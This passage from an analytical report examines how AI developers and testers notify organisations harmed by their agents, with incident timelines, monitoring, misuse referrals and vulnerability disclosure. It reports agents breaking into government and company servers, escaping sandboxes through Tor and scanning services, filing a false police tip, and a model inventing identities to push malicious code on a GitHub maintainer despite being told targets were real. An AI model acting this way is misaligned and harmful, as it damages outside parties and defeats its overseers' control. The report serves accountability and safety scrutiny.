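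In the same September post, Anthropic announced a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, "with clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". This is the closest Anthropic has come to a general commitment, but it concerns public disclosure. It resembles OpenAI's framework for public reports more than OpenAI's rule on notices, and a company could fully meet such criteria without ever notifying the owner of a damaged system. Anthropic also keeps a public list of its voluntary commitments. The version dated 23 July is from the day the search began, so it could not reflect any of the incidents.

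### Minor cases and a false tip to the police

Anthropic's next report, on 9 October, dealt with less serious behaviour. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions on certain public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

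The best-documented case is a false tip about a murder. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. On 18 July, the model filled in the page's tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page had not described a suspect. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

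Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* summarises the account the police later gave. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the department on 7 October and met with its officials the next day. A filter had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator had seen it. The police found no sign that anyone had entered their systems, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Because Anthropic had told them about the tip two days earlier, they could publish their own press release on the morning of 9 October, the day Anthropic's report came out.

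OpenAI's criterion might not have required a notice in this case. The form was open to anyone, so the model didn't bypass any security control, and the website kept working. Only the negative-impact clause could apply, and a message caught by a spam filter arguably had no impact. Anthropic notified the police anyway. Two of the other cases were milder still from a security standpoint. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Mythos 5 queried a local government's property map and a state agency's database directly, using access tokens that the sites give to any visitor's browser. The data were public, but direct access normally cost money. If Anthropic notified every agency involved, its threshold for notifying is rather low in practice.

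It is less certain that private organisations receive the same treatment. Search Engine Journal also describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's server and ran its own commands there. By ordinary security standards this was more serious than the false tip. Ghaffary and Search Engine Journal mention notices to the agencies, but neither reports one to the university. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations, partly because some of them asked it to, so it had evidently spoken to several.

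Political pressure makes the October notices harder to interpret. Ghaffary reports that Trump administration officials said on 9 October that they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. Anthropic had notified the Philadelphia police two days earlier, so it was not responding to that announcement, though the company may have expected it.

Anthropic also plans to report new cases as it identifies them, according to reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Again, this is a commitment to publish. The company claims to have notified everyone affected by the four break-ins and every government agency involved in the October cases. The range of cases has widened since July, and Anthropic has set itself no known deadline for its notices. This approach may serve an affected organisation better than a written rule that the developer applies slowly. But an organisation that has heard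 nothing cannot tell whether Anthropic found no problem, has not looked yet, or found something and decided it did not count.

### Google, Meta and Moonshot AI

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. Meta's case became public in August and involved one organisation. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari identifies Meta's model as Muse Spark and counts the case among those that exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls.

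No dated notice to any of these four organisations is publicly known. Google and Meta may well have contacted the owners privately, as Anthropic did before it published anything, and not mentioned the dates. But outsiders cannot check this, or tell whether the affected companies heard from the developer before they heard from a journalist. Anthropic's July post gives enough dates to show that three days passed between identifying the break-ins and sending the notices.

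Even less is public about Moonshot AI, and no account of how it treats affected outsiders has come to light. Moonshot and Meta have both released models that anyone can download and run, which limits what either company could promise. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer receives no logs and cannot tell whose systems the model reaches. The developer's notification criterion could cover its own training and tests, but for most other uses only the person running the model could send a notice.

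### Who sends the notice when an outside body runs the test?

Establishing that an agent has attacked a real organisation may take the transcript, the network logs and the design of the test. The transcript records what the model wrote, which commands it ran and what came back. The logs record which addresses it contacted, and the design shows which machines were supposed to exist. A developer that runs its own test holds all of this evidence, but when an outside body is involved, the evidence is often split between the two.

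The attack on the company that shared the fictional target's name shows why. Irregular had chosen the name, which happened to match a real web domain. Someone reading the transcript would have seen a model attacking a company with the expected name, and might have thought the exercise was going well. To notice the mistake, the reader would have had to compare the addresses in the logs with the list of machines Irregular had built. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that neither had known of the open internet connection.

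Anthropic sent the notices itself after finding the incidents, which was reasonable because it had done the search and its models had done the damage. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it did not mention any prior agreement with Irregular about who should contact a victim. If Irregular had discovered the earliest of the four break-ins when it happened in January, it would have had to decide whether to warn the affected company directly or tell Anthropic and wait. A firm whose business depends on developers could easily choose to wait.

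AISI, by contrast, both found the problem in its own test and sent the notices. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with several models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour and then found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

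In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. It also sent messages and files to real people through a file-transfer service, and some of these carried harmful code.

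AISI told GitHub about this before publishing its report on 4 August. They then worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with, who would include the maintainer. Going through GitHub helped because a tester may see only a username, while the platform can usually reach the person behind it. AISI says it also contacted other affected parties, but it does not identify them or give dates.

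It looked to the maintainer as if several strangers had pushed suspicious code, possibly the start of a longer campaign by criminals. A notice explaining that the strangers were all one agent in a test, and that AISI had shut the agent down, would let the project stop looking for other attackers.

AISI and Anthropic revisited the incident on 23 October. Kumari reports that Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people unconnected to the test. Testers therefore cannot count on such a model to stop once it learns that a target is real, and they need people or software watching the logs. Kumari does not report any further notices to the maintainer or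 other users.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's process would have identified the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol if AISI had not contacted the people affected. OpenAI's notification criterion refers to "its models", which could include a model that AISI was running, but OpenAI's review covers its own research and evaluation runs.

Anthropic could have settled such questions in August, when it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It asked testers to block internet access by default, check that the task is solvable, state in the prompt which systems are off limits and monitor each run as it happens. If a model goes out of bounds, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. The practices do not include finding out whose system the model reached and telling the owner.

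A workable default would be for the tester to send the notice, since testers can usually see the network traffic and know which targets were intended. The tester would need to tell the developer at the same time, because the developer's other testers may have had runs go wrong in the same way. If the tester cannot or will not contact the owner, the developer should. Confidentiality clauses would have to allow these disclosures. Anthropic's agreement with METR already lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators, but Anthropic has not said whether METR could warn an affected party that METR discovered on its own.

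### The commitments side by side

"None found" in the table means that no public rule has come to light. A company may still have an internal one.

| Developer or tester | Trigger for a notice | Deadline for a notice | Recipient | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Written criterion: possible bypass of security controls, possible loss of availability, or negative impact of misaligned behaviour | None in the criterion as reported | Affected third parties | Framework with targets of 6 or 12 business days, and no fixed timetable for larger investigations | Newsroom America; MeriTalk; Fried and Sabin |
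| Anthropic | None found; has sent notices after break-ins, unwanted form submissions and bypassed restrictions | None found | Affected organisations, public agencies and the PyPI team | Reports on 30 July, 9 September and 9 October; criteria promised | Anthropic; Ghaffary; Search Engine Journal |
| Google | None found | None found | Not established | Confirmed three cases in September | Associated Press |
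| Meta | None found | None found | Not established | One case became public in August | Associated Press; Kumari |
| Moonshot AI | None found | None found | Not established | None found | None found |
| AISI (tester) | None found; sent notices after agents targeted real people and organisations | None found | GitHub, the GitHub users involved and other affected parties | Report on 4 August; further findings on 23 October | AISI; Kumari |

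## How quickly were affected organisations told?

No developer is known to have set itself a deadline for notifying affected organisations, so past cases are the best guide to how long one may wait. The best-documented case is a break-in at Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the agency about the break-in nearly three months after it happened. In November the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case.

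### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a statistics agency. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Canberra time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

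Services Australia did not notice the break-in, and neither did OpenAI until it began reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. News reports usually give the American date of the break-in, 18 June, which puts the email 84 days later. Measured in a single time zone, the gap was just under 83 days.

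Nobody at the agency read the email for almost 36 hours, until staff made their daily check of the inbox. After testing the flaw, they confirmed on 15 September that it was real and reported the incident that day to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity for the government. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

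The government caused part of this delay, but OpenAI's choices probably added to it. Its email was about a "security vulnerability", the usual term for a flaw that somebody wants fixed, and it went to an inbox where staff expect tips from strangers. The email did mention that a model had read internal files and created a test file on the server. If OpenAI had written to the agency's head of security and opened by saying that its model had broken in, the message would probably not have waited for a daily check.

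Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September in New York, after speaking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes him as saying that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government and that the way it did so was "unacceptable". According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

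OpenAI and the government both say they have found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. The portal mainly holds statistics on health spending. But OpenAI's account of what else the agent took has changed. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI mentioned parts of internal program files, settings and a list of files, and said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. After Albanese's announcement, it described the access as limited to aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

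On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). This time it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). That was probably the most useful fact the first notice could have included, though Services Australia may have discovered it independently in the meantime.

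OpenAI's review had found activity at three other Australian agencies in mid-August:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model sent requests through a public crime-mapping tool and received configuration settings and operational logs, but no individual crime records.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
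- At the AIHW, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public. They also tried to bypass access controls, without success. In Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, researchers at Transluce and elsewhere date an attempt on the AIHW to 20 and 21 June.

The list of affected Australian government sites kept growing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports at least five at the time of a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Four days later, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks such incidents, mentioned a notice about a sixth.

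Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again at the hearing. When committee members asked why the company had not gone straight to government ministers, he agreed that it should have, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar access to Australian government websites.

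### Three intervals

The wait for a notice has three parts: the time until the developer notices that something went wrong (event to detection), the time it then takes to establish whom its agent affected and how (detection to confirmation), and the time it then takes to contact those affected (confirmation to notice). A long first interval suggests poor monitoring, while a long last one means that the developer knew whom its agent had affected but delayed telling them.

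The table covers cases with at least one known date. "Unknown" means no date has been found. The total is useful where nobody has published the date of confirmation.

| Case and date of event | Event to detection | Detection to confirmation | Confirmation to notice | Detection to notice, in total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI), 11–13 July | 8 days from the start | 1 day | Same day | 1 day | OpenAI |
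| Accounts on other services in the same attack (OpenAI), 9–13 July | At least 6 days | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; notices under way on 28 July | OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI), 19 June | At most 54 days | Unknown | Unknown | At least 29 days | Information Age |
| Three other Australian agencies (OpenAI), June | About two months | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | IT-Online |
| New South Wales government (OpenAI), around the start of October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At most 48 hours | KBC |
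| Exposed GitHub key (OpenAI), unknown; detected 25 May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Financial Express |
| RubyGems (OpenAI), 5 May–18 June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Cable and colleagues |
| German wiki (OpenAI), May–June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Cable and colleagues |
| University of New Mexico, 25–26 May, and Data USA, 28 May (developer unconfirmed) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Cable and colleagues |
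| Three break-ins (Anthropic), exact dates unknown | Unknown | At most 1 day | 3 days to the first attempts; more than 6 for one organisation | 3 to 4 days to the first attempts | Anthropic |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic), January | About seven months | Unknown | Unknown | Less than six weeks | Anthropic |
| False police tip (Anthropic), 18 July | 72 days | Unknown | Unknown | 9 days | Hindustan Times |
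| GitHub project (AISI test), unknown; detected 28 July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At most 7 days, to GitHub | AISI |
| Three companies (Google), May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Associated Press |

Where the times before and after detection are both known, most of the delay came before detection: about two thirds in the Medicare case and nearly nine tenths in the case of the false police tip. The time between detection and notification ranged from a day to at least four weeks, and the severity of the case does not explain the difference. The Philadelphia police heard about one spam-filtered form nine days after Anthropic found it, while Services Australia heard about a break-in after more than three times as long.

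Confirmation dates are available only for Hugging Face and Anthropic's July cases. For the rest, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer was still unsure or was just slow to write. The table is also unlikely to be representative. Most of these cases became public because they were serious or embarrassing, and the dates of OpenAI's many minor notices are not public.

### What outsiders found first

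In several cases, researchers or journalists reported the activity before OpenAI did. The strength of their evidence varies.

The RubyGems intrusion is the most certain case, because OpenAI acknowledged it after others had reported it. Cable and colleagues date its start to 5 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

After reviewing the work of six sets of investigators, Reuters reported on 9 September that agents had left messages on more than ten websites besides the German wiki. CNA's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* explains that many of the investigators searched for strings of data from the wiki and found identical strings on other sites from around the same time. Others matched usernames or unusual research questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Some traced the activity to addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service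 that OpenAI sometimes uses.

The matching strings are good evidence that the other sites are connected to the wiki, where OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. Strangers are unlikely to have left the same text on a German coding wiki and a Massachusetts teacher's chemistry site by chance. An Azure address alone is weak evidence, because Microsoft has many customers. The investigators' counts differed, with one researcher finding 18 sites, and Reuters could not verify every claim. The University of Toronto, which runs one of the affected link shorteners, told Reuters that it was looking into the matter, which suggests but does not prove that OpenAI had not yet explained the activity to the university.

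Transluce found its evidence on urlquery.net, a web security service that scans addresses for its visitors. Agents had used the service to get around their restrictions on internet access. Cable and colleagues identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. They are fairly confident about activity from 6 March 2026 and less confident about signs of activity from November 2025. They link at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

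The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI is stronger for some targets than for others. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the attempts on the AIHW and on Data USA, a site for American public statistics, resembled the activity of a group of agents already linked to OpenAI. It reports no such resemblance for the University of New Mexico, where agents sought a photograph from the digital library and probed the site seven times for common flaws. Five days after Transluce published, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had tried and failed to bypass the AIHW's controls, so the AIHW attribution was probably right.

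A week later, Transluce extended the search to a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in a similar way. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. The researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information. As with the attempts on Library and Archives Canada, the evidence that AI agents were responsible is better than the evidence about whose agents they were.

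Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, counted 55 websites from which it says OpenAI's agents took data. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) lists the FBI's crime data explorer and the Mayo Clinic among them. Asymmetric studied the period from March to 20 September but started work only days before publishing, so its attributions deserve more caution than those OpenAI has confirmed. Most of the data was public, so 55 is not a count of break-ins. But the agents went well beyond ordinary research when they looked for exposed configuration files, created accounts and sent requests through other services.

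These investigators all relied on traces in places they could search, such as wikis, scanning services and archives. An agent that logs in with a valid password and reads a private file may leave no trace in those places. Outsiders can therefore alert some owners before the developer does, but they would have difficulty finding the cases where an owner most needs a notice.

### How much does the volume of logs explain?

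OpenAI's 50-petabyte review covers billions of runs, going back to November 2025. According to Information Age, it costs more than $500,000 a day.

That volume explains part of the delay before detection. From 19 June until 20 July, when it matched its evidence with Hugging Face's, OpenAI had not yet started the review that would find the Medicare break-in, so that first month of delay had more to do with monitoring than with the size of the archive. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every training and inference workload that used tools. The review then took at most 23 days, which seems quick for so much data.

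The volume of logs explains much less of the 29 days after 12 August, because by then OpenAI had found the case and written it up. The security team may have needed to reconstruct what the agent had done, and the review was producing other cases that needed attention. Kwon told the hearing that staff had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is a reasonable aim, but the notice OpenAI sent after four weeks was still wrong, or at least incomplete, about credentials. A short warning in August would have let Services Australia start looking at its own server, where it could have found some of the missing facts.

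Kwon also said that staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This may explain why they wrote to a security inbox rather than a minister's office, but not why they took 29 days to do so.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement from 5 September in which OpenAI said it was continuing to notify parties that its models had affected less seriously than Hugging Face, so it had not forgotten about notices. By then it had known about the Medicare break-in for at least 24 days, and it did not write to the agency for several more. The most charitable explanation is that OpenAI was working through a queue of cases, but a break-in at a government health agency should have been near the front.

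OpenAI has since admitted that it should have done more to notify the government promptly after discovering the breaches, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties before it fully understood what had happened, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that he promised them regular updates. OpenAI could have notified Services Australia roughly four weeks earlier if it had followed this practice in August.

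### Faster detection

OpenAI has put much of its effort into the first interval. In August it set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity reaching its monitoring system. Business Today reports that by October the system covered all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, as well as internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Automated monitors look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and actions, and serious cases go to a person.

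OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In the real incident, the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came six days after the intrusion had ended. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

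The September case is better evidence than the replay because it was live. The replay used an attack OpenAI had already studied in detail, and a system that catches a familiar attack may miss an unfamiliar one. Neither result shows how many incidents go undetected. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes signs that OpenAI's agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September, after the company announced the wider monitoring.

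Once an agent has reached another organisation, an early alert shortens the time the developer takes to notice, but not the time it then takes to tell that organisation. If the new system had flagged the Medicare break-in within 15 minutes and OpenAI had then taken the same 29 days to write, the email would have arrived on 18 July, a month after the break-in.

After an alert, somebody still has to find out who owns the system, work out what the agent did there, decide whether the case warrants a notice and find a person who will read it. More alerts mean more of this work, so notices could become slower if OpenAI does not add staff. Live monitoring also cannot speed up the discovery of incidents that happened before OpenAI switched it on, so the parties affected by them still depend on the review of old logs.

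One recent notification was much faster. Kwon told the hearing that, the week before, real-time monitoring had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. It is unclear from KBC's report whether the 48 hours began with the hack or with its discovery. By then OpenAI had also adopted its practice of notifying early and was about to face questions from an Australian parliamentary committee, so monitoring may not be the only reason for the speed.

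## Do developers warn the targets of misuse and the makers of flawed software?

The notices described so far concern harm done by a developer's own agents. Developers also learn of customers using a model against someone, and of flaws a model has found in someone's software, and the outsiders affected need to know. Both situations arose well before July 2026, and developers had already written rules for parts of them.

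### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

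The 13-page report mentions telling the affected organisations only twice, both times briefly. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic "notified affected entities as appropriate" while it banned accounts and worked with the authorities. Near the end, the report adds that Anthropic shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate".

Anthropic does not explain the qualifier or say how many notices it sent. It may have warned every organisation the group got into but none where the attack failed. It may also have skipped an organisation that already knew, or delayed telling one because investigators wanted it to wait. Readers can easily miss the qualifier, and eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* omitted it, reporting that Anthropic had "notified affected parties".

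The targets needed a notice because banning a customer from Claude does not end an intrusion. In one case, the group had Claude create a hidden user account in a victim's database, which only the victim could close. There were also signs that the group later gave other teams lasting access.

If the notices went out within the ten days, they were much faster than OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, which came at least 29 days after detection. Anthropic also had good reason to check its facts first, because Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. A developer that believed such claims without checking would warn organisations about break-ins that never happened.

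### Targets, other companies and the police

Anthropic also told the authorities and "industry partners" about GTG-1002. The authorities can investigate and perhaps prosecute, and other companies can use technical indicators, such as the addresses an attack came from, to block the same attackers. Neither report replaces a notice to the target, because a chemical manufacturer with an intruder in its database learns of it only if somebody passes the warning on.

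OpenAI puts more weight on sharing in its February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. It observes that attackers rarely stick to one platform, or even one AI model, and says it shares its findings so that industry and society can recognise and avoid such threats. This makes sense for covert influence campaigns, one of the report's main subjects, because their target is often the public. Sharing findings this way is less useful to a particular company that somebody has broken into.

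Usage policies do not provide for warning the targets of misuse. OpenAI prohibits threats, violence and the destruction of property or systems, and can ban customers who break these rules. It explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that most enforcement happens "directly between OpenAI and the user". It may contact others in some sensitive cases, but it does not list the target of an attack among them.

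### When OpenAI goes to the police

OpenAI's rule for referring a user to the police is more definite, and the company has changed it. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT user's descriptions of gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) says that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. DW reports that on 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school.

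O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that, at the time of the ban, the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required.

OpenAI's published wording has become broader since August 2025, when it wrote that it "may refer" a case involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*). In the version of 28 April 2026, OpenAI writes that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording does not require the harm to be serious or physical, or the user to have mentioned a target, a method or a time.

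O'Leary's letter of 26 February dates the more flexible criteria to "several months ago", before the Tumbler Ridge attack. The attack led OpenAI to explain the change. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, review the thresholds of its automated systems and get better at spotting banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the original account if it discovered it today.

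OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement have risen sharply. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, puts the earlier figure at about 15 to 30 a year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports more than 200 in that quarter, a pace that would make the yearly total roughly 25 to 50 times the old one. The comparison is rough because OpenAI itself published no earlier figure, and user growth or a different way of counting could account for part of the increase.

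The number of referrals also doesn't show how many were justified. OpenAI claims that its referrals are disrupting violent plots and cites the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. A court has yet to decide whether the farmer was dangerous. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested in June and his referral cannot be one of the 200.

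OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, with anonymised examples and supporting data. According to Rijo, OpenAI has not promised to break referrals down by country.

A referral can protect the person under threat, but only through the police. In the Brazilian case, the man is barred from approaching his son. OpenAI has not published a rule for warning a threatened person directly. There are good reasons to leave this to the police, who can identify someone a user calls only "my teacher" and judge whether a warning might provoke an attack.

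### Reasons to keep quiet

Much of the argument inside OpenAI has been about privacy. Mint reports that at a meeting in the summer of 2025, investigators wanted to go to the police far more often, while the legal team wanted to give users more privacy. The company also said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

The staff discussed a Tennessee student who appeared to be planning a school shooting and a Texas teenager who role-played one in detail. OpenAI had reported the Tennessee student but never reported the Texas teenager, who had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by him since, but that does not show that OpenAI was right not to report him, given what it knew at the time.

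Privacy is a much weaker reason not to warn a company hacked by a customer than not to report the customer to the police. The warning can describe the intrusion and the stolen passwords without naming the customer or quoting the conversation. A false alarm also does less harm. The company may waste a day checking its servers, whereas a user whom OpenAI wrongly reports may have armed police come to their home.

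Some apparent attacks are security tests that the target has commissioned. The GTG-1002 operators falsely told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, but some customers who say this are telling the truth. Notifying the target of a genuine test would be unnecessary but mostly harmless.

A live investigation is a better reason to wait, because a victim that suddenly changes all its passwords could alert the intruders before the authorities have traced them. But this reason lapses when the investigation ends, and a written rule could require developers to notify the victim then, which "as appropriate" does not.

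These reasons are weak when the developer's own agent caused the harm in training or testing, because there is usually no customer whose privacy is at stake and no criminal to tip off. If anything, one would expect developers to have firmer rules for misaligned behaviour than for misuse.

### How a flaw gets reported

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw checks that it is real and reports it privately to the software's maker. For open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the report goes to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maker writes and releases a fix, users install it, and the finder publishes the details.

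The finder first reports a flaw privately to the software's maker because a public report would also reach criminals. The finder eventually publishes it because a maker under no pressure may never fix the flaw, and because users need a reason to update. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* gives 90 days as the usual time allowed for a fix.

OpenAI reported the flaws in JFrog's Artifactory this way in July 2026, and JFrog released a fix. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) had argued that such reporting would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. The company's policy covers flaws it discovers while using other companies' software, which fits the Artifactory case. A security engineer reviews each finding before OpenAI sends a report. OpenAI typically includes the flaw's impact, the affected versions and the steps to reproduce it, and usually writes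 to the maker's security address. This practice may help explain why OpenAI reported the Medicare break-in as if it were a flaw in a product.

### Deadlines and exceptions

OpenAI sets no deadline for disclosing a flaw and normally waits for the maker's consent before publishing it. It may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, if it cannot reach the maker, or if the maker seems unlikely to act. It can also do so when the law requires it or when publication is essential to protect people's safety, privacy or property. It may share the details with government cybersecurity bodies instead of the public.

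Anthropic does set deadlines, and they are about to become much shorter. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or once a fix is out, if that is sooner. For earlier reports the limit remains 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also provides for several complications:

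- **A fix in progress.** The maker can ask for another 14 days.
- **A flaw already under attack.** The target drops to seven days, with a possible extension of seven more.
- **No reply.** After 15 days Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the deadline expires.
- **A fix that users still have to install.** Anthropic generally holds back the full technical details for 30 days after the release.

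Anthropic keeps the right to depart from these targets. In June 2026, the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the old 90-day deadline without being published.

The new policy covers open-source software, and closed-source software only where Anthropic has permission to look for flaws. The companies that Claude broke into during tests had not given that permission, so the policy would probably not apply if Claude got in through a flaw in a company's own private software. The company would then have to rely on Anthropic to notify it, and Anthropic has published no criterion for sending such notices.

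Contracts can also prevent warnings. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives about 50 large companies and infrastructure operators access to Claude Mythos to look for software flaws. Their agreements at first restricted what they could share with others. Tech Brew reports that the partners requested this restriction.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected in a letter that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks, according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had also privately pressed Anthropic to allow such warnings. Anthropic loosened its contract terms in May.

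### Waiting for the first report

The 30-day and 45-day deadlines limit how long the public waits to learn of a flaw after the software's maker has been told. Anthropic aims to tell the maker "as soon as possible" after finding a flaw, but neither it nor OpenAI sets a deadline for doing so.

Models now find flaws faster than people can check them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which had fixed 629 of them to its knowledge. Its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had reached the maintainers after this review. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, without outside review.

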